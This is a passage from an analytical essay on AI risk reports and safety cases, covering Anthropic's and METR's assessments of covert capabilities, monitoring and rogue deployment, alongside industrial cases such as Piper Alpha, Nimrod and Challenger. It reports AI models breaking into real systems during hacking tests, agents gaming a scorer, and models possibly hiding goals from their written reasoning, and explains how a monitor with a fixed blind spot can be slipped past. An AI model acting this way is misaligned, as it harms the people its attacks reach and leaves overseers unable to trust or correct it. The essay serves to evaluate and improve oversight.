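Anthropic makes eight claims in support of its ratings. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company depends on. In tests, the models did poorly at reasoning without writing out their steps, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising what they were doing, and acting only when they were unlikely to be caught.

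This claim is not in any cell of the table, but most of the cells depend on it. Anthropic argues, for instance, that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely because the company has not seen it in earlier models, in its monitoring or in its alignment tests. That is good evidence only if the company would have detected a misaligned model. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false.

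Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that, if the first claim is true, unknown pervasive misalignment has a probability of 1% and safeguards miss 30% of the harm, which gives a product of 0.003. If the claim is false, the probability might be 10% and safeguards might miss 90% of the harm, which gives 0.09, thirty times as much. Even with only a 10% chance that the claim is false, the overall result is 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.0117, almost four times the first result. More than three quarters of this total comes from the case in which the claim is false, so Anthropic could improve the estimate more by testing that claim than by refining the others.

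It is difficult to test because a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them during the test. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, and adds that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

Some evidence from the company's own work also weakens the claim. According to Mowshowitz, the report discloses that training put considerable grading pressure on models' written reasoning. When a grader rewards or penalises reasoning, a model may learn to write what the grader likes instead of what is guiding its actions. In one of the hacking tests in which a Claude model reached real systems, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was not, and judged that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited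 the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

These findings show that written reasoning can be an unreliable record of what a model has taken in, but not that the model was hiding a plan. Anthropic considers the model's actions misaligned but narrow in scope, since the models in all four incidents kept trying to solve the exercise. AISI's December finding that newer models are harder to monitor does not refute a claim about July, because it concerns later models, but it does make it harder to make the same claim about them.

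### Many attempts, one blind spot

Anthropic also argues that, for most harm that would start inside the company, a misaligned model would probably have to try several times, monitors would be watching many of the attempts and would catch at least one, and staff would then step in.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 gives a figure for one of these steps. METR examined the use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's report, monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of being caught, a model that tried three times would be caught at least once 99.2% of the time.

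The argument from repeated attempts requires evidence that the monitors' failures vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the monitors always catch four methods out of five and never catch the fifth. A model that used only the fifth could try a thousand times without setting off an alarm. If the model was equally likely to settle on any of the five, the chance of catching it would stay at 80% however often it tried.

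It also requires the attempts to happen where someone is looking. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic noticed its own models' attacks on real systems only when events at OpenAI prompted a search. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in another safeguard. That gap did not concern misalignment, but it is relevant to the third factor in Anthropic's formula because the filters could not prevent anything while they were off.

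METR's conclusion in May was more guarded than a rating of "very low". METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without their company's knowledge or permission. It also reviewed 44 documented incidents of misalignment. METR's conclusion does not directly contradict Anthropic, since a small rogue deployment need not lead to a catastrophe.

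### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low" until August 2026, when it raised the rating to "low". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) used the "very low" rating in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) kept it for Claude Mythos Preview in April, although the company thought the risk was higher than for earlier models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had described the risk from Mythos 5 as "low", because the body of the document said "very low".

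Anthropic said that it had raised the rating because recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain, but that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's test of Mythos 5 when it published the report. The Next Web describes the change as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence.

That distinction is mistaken, because the incidents were new evidence about how models behave and how long a company can take to notice. Greater uncertainty can also raise an estimate by itself, as Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments shows. If a risk estimated at 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of really being 1 in 100, the average risk is about 1 in 1,700. Raising the rating was therefore right, even if each of the original arguments still looked sound.

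Mowshowitz also thinks "low" is right, and points out that the total could hardly have been lower, because it includes the risk of engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rates as "low". The argument for that rating is that a capable hidden flaw is hard to plant undetected, and that few people would have a reason to plant one that leads to catastrophe.

### What METR found, and what it could not show

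METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times. It has usually accepted the conclusion and objected to the reasoning.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument considered only full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

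METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the February evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a field of research. Because the original argument was weak, its correct conclusion gives little reason to trust the next one from the same source.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment part of the August report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence but not check the evidence itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz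 (2026) summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

METR had much more information when it turned to automated research in November, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy refers to AI doubling the pace of progress compared with the time before AI assistance, and Anthropic had concluded that its models fell short of that.

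Such a threshold is hard to apply because the size of a model's improvement can depend on the measure used. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, well above the 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index of capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress.

Readers cannot settle the disagreement themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. The assessment adds that much of this material was ambiguous and that researchers at both organisations were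 unsure how to interpret it. More access made the review more credible, but it did not produce a number that outsiders could recalculate.

### Gaps in the lists

PRA for AI has the broadest scope because its taxonomy includes harms to society that a developer might not consider its responsibility. A single SaferAI scenario covers much less but describes each step in enough detail for readers to dispute it. Anthropic's list is deliberately limited. Its three main dangers do not include cyberattacks, and its account of misalignment focuses on intentional harm, leaving out honest mistakes and careless work.

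That last choice matters because much of the harm OpenAI's agents did in July was incidental to their attempt to fool a scorer. Mowshowitz regards this as misalignment in a high-stakes setting, and thinks a search for deliberate sabotage would tend to miss it. METR's Frontier Risk Report also had a gap, since it did not cover indirect ways AI could undermine human control.

Anthropic's seventh claim is that its list of pathways is sufficient. Mowshowitz is unconvinced, because the company chose the eight pathways and then explained how it had dealt with each. Success against dangers the company had in mind is poor evidence that its safeguards would work against one it hadn't considered. The claim would be more persuasive if outsiders drew up a new list of dangers after the safeguards were in place, and the safeguards dealt with those too.

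Assessors can also check a list of possible failures against incidents, asking whether an existing entry would have led someone to look for each one. After a year of such checks, Microsoft's list of ways agents can fail needed seven new categories. The rate at which new entries appear gives a rough idea of how much is missing, though a list that needed none would still be incomplete. Jackson and colleagues doubt that AI assessors can ever define the possible failures as fully as nuclear engineers do, because general-purpose systems operate in settings without fixed limits.

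### Checking an estimate against events

Assessors cannot test an estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year by waiting for catastrophes, but they can check the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. The three approaches differ in how easy they make this.

A SaferAI-style scenario is the easiest to check. The invented hospital model predicts 10 successful attacks a year if AI makes no difference and about 57 if it helps attackers greatly. Chance would very rarely produce so large a difference, so a reliable count after one year would show which prediction was closer. That count would be hard to get because companies hide some attacks and investigators may not know whether the attackers used AI. A correct prediction about ordinary attacks would also provide little evidence about a rare attack on a much larger scale.

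The bands in PRA for AI need a different check, in which an assessor tests many scenarios at once. A single scenario with a 1 in 1,000 chance will probably not occur whether its band is right or wrong. But if 1,000 distinct scenarios are in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per year, between one and ten should occur each year on average. If the band is right, the chance that none occur in three years is at most 5%. This check works only if the scenarios are largely independent and specific enough for people to agree on whether each has happened.

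The incidents of July led Anthropic to change one of its ratings, but the company had not said beforehand how many incidents, or what kind, would justify a change. It also changed its threshold for automated research in the August report. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should be much more reluctant to do so. There may be good reasons for a particular change, but if a company can redefine the threshold after seeing the results, crossing it no longer tests the earlier estimate.

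A prediction can also go unchallenged because nobody notices the event that contradicts it. One of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The report on that model's risks came out in February, but Anthropic did not find the incident until August, when staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR.

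## Safety cases: the written argument that a system is safe enough

Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" come with a written argument, which readers can examine even though they cannot recalculate the risk. Engineers call such an argument a safety case, or an assurance case when it covers more than safety. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, contrasts this with following a standard, which essentially lists the evidence that engineers must produce, such as test results. In an assurance case, engineers must also explain why their evidence supports a particular claim about their system.

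### A claim and its support

A safety case starts with a claim about a system in a stated use. Its writers split this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and they give a reason for each step. Many draw the result in goal structuring notation, a kind of flow chart.

Take the spacecraft that fires its engine to enter orbit around the Moon. Part of its safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

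- Claim: when the computer orders a shutdown, the chance that fuel keeps flowing is below one in a million.
  - Sub-claim 1: each of the two valves in the pipe sticks open less than once in 1,000 uses.
    - Evidence: each valve passed 3,000 tests without a failure.
    - Reason: the tests matched the pressure and temperature of the flight.
  - Sub-claim 2: the valves fail independently.
    - Evidence: they have different makers and separate power supplies.
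    - Reason: the engineers know of nothing else that could disable both.

An engineer then notices that the tests used filtered fuel, whereas the spacecraft's tank sheds grit. A reason to think that a step in the argument fails is called a defeater. This one undermines sub-claim 1, because 3,000 tests with clean fuel are weak evidence of how a valve performs with grit in it. It also undermines sub-claim 2, because the same fuel runs through both valves. If grit gets into the pipe on one flight in 500 and then jams both valves half the time, fuel keeps flowing on one flight in 1,000. That is a thousand times the rate in the main claim, even though all the evidence is still true.

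The engineers could fit a filter and repeat the tests with dirty fuel. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want the people writing a safety case to search for defeaters as they develop it and to record how they resolved each one, so that reviewers can check their work. Some doubts will remain, and the writers have to judge whether those doubts are small enough to accept.

### Piper Alpha

Britain first required safety cases in 1984, for hazardous sites on land, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The requirement did not cover oil platforms. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump that was undergoing maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fire burst pipelines that linked the platform to others nearby. The disaster killed 167 people.

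Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His report made 106 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted them all (Barrell, 1992). The main one was to give responsibility for offshore safety to a single regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Under rules that took effect in 1993, the operator of each installation had to show HSE that it managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

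The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995, inspectors reading the first cases had raised 13 problems that companies had to solve before acceptance, and 575 more that might prevent it. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. Another promised heat protection for the route to a rig's lifeboats. A third could not show that the risks to a rig's crew were tolerable, so it withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

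### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed the year before. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, records that BAE Systems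 left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It concludes that careful work would have exposed the danger of fire and prevented the accident. Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was one of those left unresolved. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

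The review also found faults in military safety cases generally. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but seldom whether the argument was right. Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases during an inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash.

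### Looking for support

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An engineer whose task is to show that an aircraft is safe has a reason to stop looking once the argument seems good enough. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this among the problems that both Haddon-Cave and Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, see in safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of a project, but find the objection about confirmation bias credible.

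Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. The review recommended that the ministry rename them "risk cases", write them in-house, keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York suggested changing the main claim from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled", and listing where they are not.

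These changes would bring in people who knew about the leaks, but authors who work for the operator may also want the aircraft to keep flying. For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that reviewers also read a second document arguing that the system is dangerous, as in a trial. The paper calls this second document a "risk case", although Haddon-Cave used that name for a single document. This addresses the bias more directly, provided that the opposing authors have the same access to evidence as the developer. Otherwise they can only challenge what the developer chose to disclose.

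### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

HSE compared the calculated risk on 13 offshore installations before and after the improvements in their safety cases. The expected number of deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for most of the fall.

The companies calculated these numbers themselves and included work they had planned but not yet finished. HSE also warned that other laws, commercial modernisation and the shock of Piper Alpha had probably contributed. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks. But more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, although the system depends on the operators writing them.

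Leveson draws the opposite lesson from the record. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, quotes the claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". That comparison is weak evidence that safety cases cause harm, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules and Britain introduced safety cases there in response to a terrible accident. A better test would compare similar platforms with and without safety cases over many years, but Habli and colleagues find little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve. A regulator can use them to find real faults, as the inspectors' list of repairs shows, but the company that produced Nimrod's safety case did not fix the worst fault on its own list.

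### What counts as safe enough

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death. That risk was about 1 in 2,000 per year, so the goal is about 1 in 2 million per year. The NRC set a similar goal for cancer deaths and uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. These goals guide its rules and decisions, but a plant can meet the rules without proving that it meets the goals. The worldwide record of roughly one meltdown per 4,000 years of reactor operation is worse than the benchmark, though most of those reactors were outside the NRC's control.

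British law instead requires operators to reduce risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, so they may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a fire wall on a platform with 100 workers would cut each worker's risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 per year, preventing one death every 20 years on average. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million and the wall costs £3 million, it should build the wall, because £3 million is not grossly more than £2 million. It could refuse if the wall cost £100 million.

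HSE also treats 1 in 1,000 per year as roughly the highest risk any worker should bear. Seven of the 13 installations in its study started above that level, and one of them, which normally had no crew, stayed above it. Operators below the limit still have to look for reasonable improvements, whereas if they only had to meet a numerical goal, they could stop once they met it.

AI companies have mostly set thresholds on capability, such as a model's ability to automate research or help someone make a biological weapon. A threshold on risk would instead limit the probability or expected amount of harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example, a limit of 0.1% on the chance of catastrophe during a deployment, with lower limits for worse catastrophes. The two kinds of threshold can lead to different conclusions about the same model. If a company offers a capable hacking model to 50 vetted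 customers and later publishes its weights, the model's capability stays the same but the risk becomes much higher.

Companies prefer capability thresholds partly because they can test a model's abilities before release, whereas estimating the risk takes much more than a test score. It also makes sense to use a capability threshold to trigger closer analysis of the risk. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that passed a certain capability threshold would need a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misalignment to "acceptable levels". But unless the company says in advance what "acceptable" means, reviewers cannot tell whether the case has succeeded.

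### Cannot, could not, would not

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that a developer could make into four types.

| Argument | What the developer tries to show | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the harm, even without safeguards | The model can do the test tasks, or new tools make it more capable |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model and its users even if they tried | They find a way past the safeguards that testers missed |
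| Trustworthiness | The model could do the harm but would not | It meets conditions unlike the tests, or learns to fake good behaviour |
| Deference | Trusted AI advisers judge the model to be safe | Nobody can show that the advisers deserve trust |

To argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, a developer has testers think of ways to cause one and design tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to complete. The developer then trains the model on examples of the tasks. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability, unless it is failing on purpose or the testers overlooked an easier plan.

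Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the table as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rely mostly on inability arguments, which would stop working once models crossed dangerous thresholds. This has happened for hacking. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during tests in 2026, so their developers can no longer argue that such models are unable to attack anyone. The incidents also count against the next two arguments in the table, because the safeguards around the tests failed and the models did attack.

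An argument from control still depends on the model's limits, because the developer has to show that the model cannot get past particular monitors and barriers. It therefore also tends to fail as models become more capable, though later than the argument from inability. A capable model could be trustworthy, but the evidence for trustworthiness often depends on the model being weak, because a capable model could recognise a test and behave well only there. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers would probably need fundamental advances in research before they could show that a model isn't doing this. Deference has the same problem, because developers must first show that the advisers are trustworthy.

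A real safety case can combine these arguments for different parts of a system. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers assess each part alone and then assess what the parts could do together. In OpenAI's hacking test, a safety case limited to what one agent could do would have left out the hundreds of agents that shared discoveries.

### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic wrote its 2025 report on sabotage as practice for the cases its policy would later require. Bowman and colleagues called it a "risk report" because they were describing the existing level of risk, and did not claim to have reached a level set in advance. The main report, by Anthropic (2025), covers Claude Opus 4 and relies on three claims:

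1. The model is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The first two are arguments from inability, and the third is an argument from trustworthiness. Anthropic adds monitoring and security, which are control. It then goes through nine routes to catastrophe and rates how much each argument helps. Four of them show how the balance changes:

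| Route | What the model would have to do | Lack of dangerous goals | Monitoring and similar safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back effort on safety research | Many simple acts | Strong | Weak |
| Leaking company secrets | A few simple acts | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying its weights to outside computers | A few complex acts | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unauthorised inside the company | Some complex acts | Moderate | Weak |

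Anthropic considers leaks the least well guarded route, because a single simple act could be enough to cause one, and the model's poor performance on long tasks would not prevent that. Anthropic also expects a leak to do much less harm than the other routes.

The most useful part may be a table of findings that would undermine the argument. One is a new model whose reasoning has improved by at least as much as three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. Another is a new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on a test of sabotage skills. Because Anthropic wrote these down beforehand, outsiders can check whether the case still applies. The case had already lapsed by the time Anthropic published the report in October 2025, because the company had released two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the argument did not cover.

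METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low but disputed parts of the second and third claims. Anthropic's evidence for the second claim included a test in which the model had to carry out a harmful task secretly while doing an ordinary one. The model could not avoid mentioning the secret task when it wrote out its reasoning. METR accepted that the model was poor at hiding complicated schemes, but argued that hiding a goal may be simple and that training could teach a model not to write about its goals at all. A model might also recognise a test without writing out any reasoning. METR therefore thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out distorted results in its tests of the model's goals.

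METR had also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised the report. Anthropic attributes the error to internal miscommunication.

This correction was a defeater that, like the grit in the fuel, weakened the claims above it. Such pressure makes written reasoning less trustworthy, which weakens the second claim and the monitoring that relies on that reasoning. It also weakens the third claim, because Anthropic had argued that a model faking good behaviour would probably reveal this in writing. METR still accepted the conclusion because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had behaved much as their tests predicted, but both reasons become weaker as models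 improve.

The review shows what a well-informed critic can add and how much depends on the developer's cooperation. METR interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers, and could not verify the company's estimates of the computing power used in training.

### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case would be easier to compare with a risk threshold if its authors stated how confident they were in the conclusion. That confidence depends partly on how their doubts about the sub-claims are related. Suppose the conclusion needs ten sub-claims to be true, and the authors are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If at most one sub-claim can be false, the chance is 50%. If the only doubt is about a shared flaw that would make all ten false, the chance is 95%.

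Researchers have proposed many methods for this calculation, some using Bayesian networks and others the Belief and Plausibility approach that Lohn applies to AI. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. They tested 12 of the methods by altering their inventors' examples, and found that all 12 could produce implausible results (Rushby, 2017).

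Rushby attributes this to the methods treating a safety case as a collection of evidence and ignoring the logic that connects it. For example, if a conclusion needs three sub-claims to be true, and confidence in them is 99%, 99% and 10%, a simple average gives 69%, but the chance that all three are true cannot exceed 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore attach probabilities only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. Under that approach, Anthropic and METR would have to settle their dispute about hidden reasoning before anyone calculated a probability for Opus 4.

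Anthropic did not give a precise probability, saying that it did not understand the nine routes well enough for its staff to agree on one. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can check whether the "very low" risk from Opus 4 would have met a limit such as 0.1%.

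## Who decides to proceed: launch reviews, outside assessors and law

Once the risks are written down, someone has to decide whether to go ahead. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold. Their managers reversed the advice before midnight.

### The Challenger decision

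Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the booster segments. The designers intended the second ring as a backup for the first, but tests in 1977 showed that the pressure at ignition bent the joint slightly open, so the second ring might not seal. In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, which meant that NASA no longer counted on the backup. Three months later, it waived its rule against flying without a backup.

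Hot gas had already damaged a ring on the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, eroding 1.3 millimetres of rubber about 7 millimetres thick. Such damage became common in 1984. Thiokol's engineers calculated that a ring could lose 2.4 millimetres and still seal, and they kept recommending flight. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas blew soot past the first ring in two joints. That April, gas burned through the first ring of a nozzle joint and began to erode the second. NASA then made the seals a formal constraint on launch, but Lawrence Mulloy, its manager for the boosters, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that the senior officials who approved launches knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

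The forecast for 28 January put the joints at about −2 °C, roughly 13 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers pointed out that the January 1985 launch, with joints at 12 °C, had produced the worst soot, and they recommended waiting until the joints were at least that warm. NASA's managers answered that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 24 °C, so the evidence did not show that cold was to blame.

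Both sides were looking at flights with damage. Nobody put up a chart that included the flights without it:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 17 °C or below | 4 | 0 |
| 19 °C or above | 3 | 16 |

Of the 8,855 ways to pick four of these 23 flights, only 35 contain nothing but damaged flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all have damage was therefore about 1 in 250. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the full record to estimate at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at −1 °C, compared with about 2% at 16 °C. The managers had no such estimate, though any estimate for −1 °C is shaky because it is so far below the temperature of the coldest of the 23 flights.

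Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, blamed the engineers' charts in *Visual Explanations* (1997). Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, replied with three co-authors in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that the engineers did not have all the temperatures that night. This is a fair defence of the engineers, but less of one for NASA and Thiokol, which had known for a year that the coldest launch had the worst soot and could have assembled the table in that time.

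George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and were gone for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague went through the evidence again. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said management would have to decide, and told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers agreed to recommend a launch without asking the engineers to vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so a manager in Utah signed instead.

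Mulloy and his colleagues did not tell the officials above them about the argument. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice to accommodate a major customer. NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its hardware was safe to fly, but Boisjoly testified that during the call the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe.

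### Did deviations become normal, or did managers overrule engineers?

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that nobody had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The first damaged ring was a surprise, because the design did not allow for any damage. Engineers analysed it, found a margin of safety, and accepted it. After that, another damaged ring looked familiar, and slightly worse damage looked like a small step. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. On this account, the managers on the call followed NASA's rules, which favoured numbers over hunches. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger and could only say that the cold was a move "away from goodness".

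Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that this account explains the launch decision by culture instead of power. In his view, people with authority wanted to launch and overrode people without it. McDonald also held the managers responsible in *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009).

Vaughan better explains the years before the accident, when Thiokol's own engineers repeatedly recommended flying with damaged seals, while Perrow better explains the last evening. No engineer argued for the launch during Thiokol's private discussion, so the cold had not become normal to them. The accounts also suggest different remedies. If the managers were at fault, NASA could replace them or give the engineers more power, but new managers would eventually make the same mistake if the fault lay in how the organisation handled small surprises.

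### Columbia and the separation of technical authority

Seventeen years later, NASA had different managers, but the foam that broke Columbia's wing in January 2003 had a history much like that of the O-rings. NASA's requirements did not allow the external tank to shed foam that could hit the Shuttle, but the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. Engineers came to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a piece dented a booster, and NASA kept flying while it looked for the cause.

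After Columbia's launch, engineers tried three times to get military images of the wing. Managers did not see the need and let the requests drop. The board noted that the engineers again had to prove a danger, this time without the pictures that could have proved it. It also found that the safety office NASA had created after Challenger had little control over safety staff at the space centres, who still depended on the Shuttle programme for funding.

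The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority with its own budget and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to waive technical requirements. NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety, and crew health. A programme manager who wants to accept a risk to the crew needs the agreement of these authorities and the consent of the people who will take the risk. Anyone who still objects can appeal, as far as NASA's administrator.

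NASA's administrator can still overrule objections from the chief engineer and the head of safety. Both voted against a Shuttle launch in July 2006 because more foam might come off, but administrator Michael Griffin decided to fly. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could have waited on the space station for a rescue. The Shuttle came home safely. The new rules had brought the objection to the person who decided, though they did not make it binding, whereas in 1986 the equivalent objection stopped two levels below the person deciding.

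### The Artemis II heat shield

When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned in December 2022, its heat shield had lost charred material in more than a hundred places, which NASA's models had not predicted. The capsule survived, and the next one already had the same kind of shield. As with the first eroded O-ring on the space shuttle, the danger was that people could take survival as evidence that it was safe to fly again.

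NASA spent about two years investigating the cause. Tests showed that gas had built up inside the shield's material when the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose, and came down again. The outer layer was not porous enough to let the gas out, so it cracked. An independent team reviewed the work. In December 2024, NASA announced that Artemis II would fly with its existing shield and return on a different path that would give gas less time to build up.

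Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on the first Shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia, argued that NASA still could not predict how the cracks would grow and was repeating its old mistake. In January 2026, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, brought Camarda and other critics together with the engineers and let reporters attend. The meeting satisfied some of the critics, but not Camarda. Isaacman approved the shield, and after the flight in April NASA found it had performed as expected.

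NASA again flew with a known defect over an expert's objection, but this time it had reproduced the damage on the ground and made a prediction that the flight could prove wrong, and the administrator had heard the objection in person. NASA was still judging its own spacecraft, because no outside agency licenses the launches NASA carries out itself. Neither Camarda nor the independent reviewers could have stopped the mission.

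### OpenAI's rules for training

AI companies also judge for themselves whether to proceed. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether to start or continue a run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on the tasks a model attempts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the complexity that comes with new levels of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

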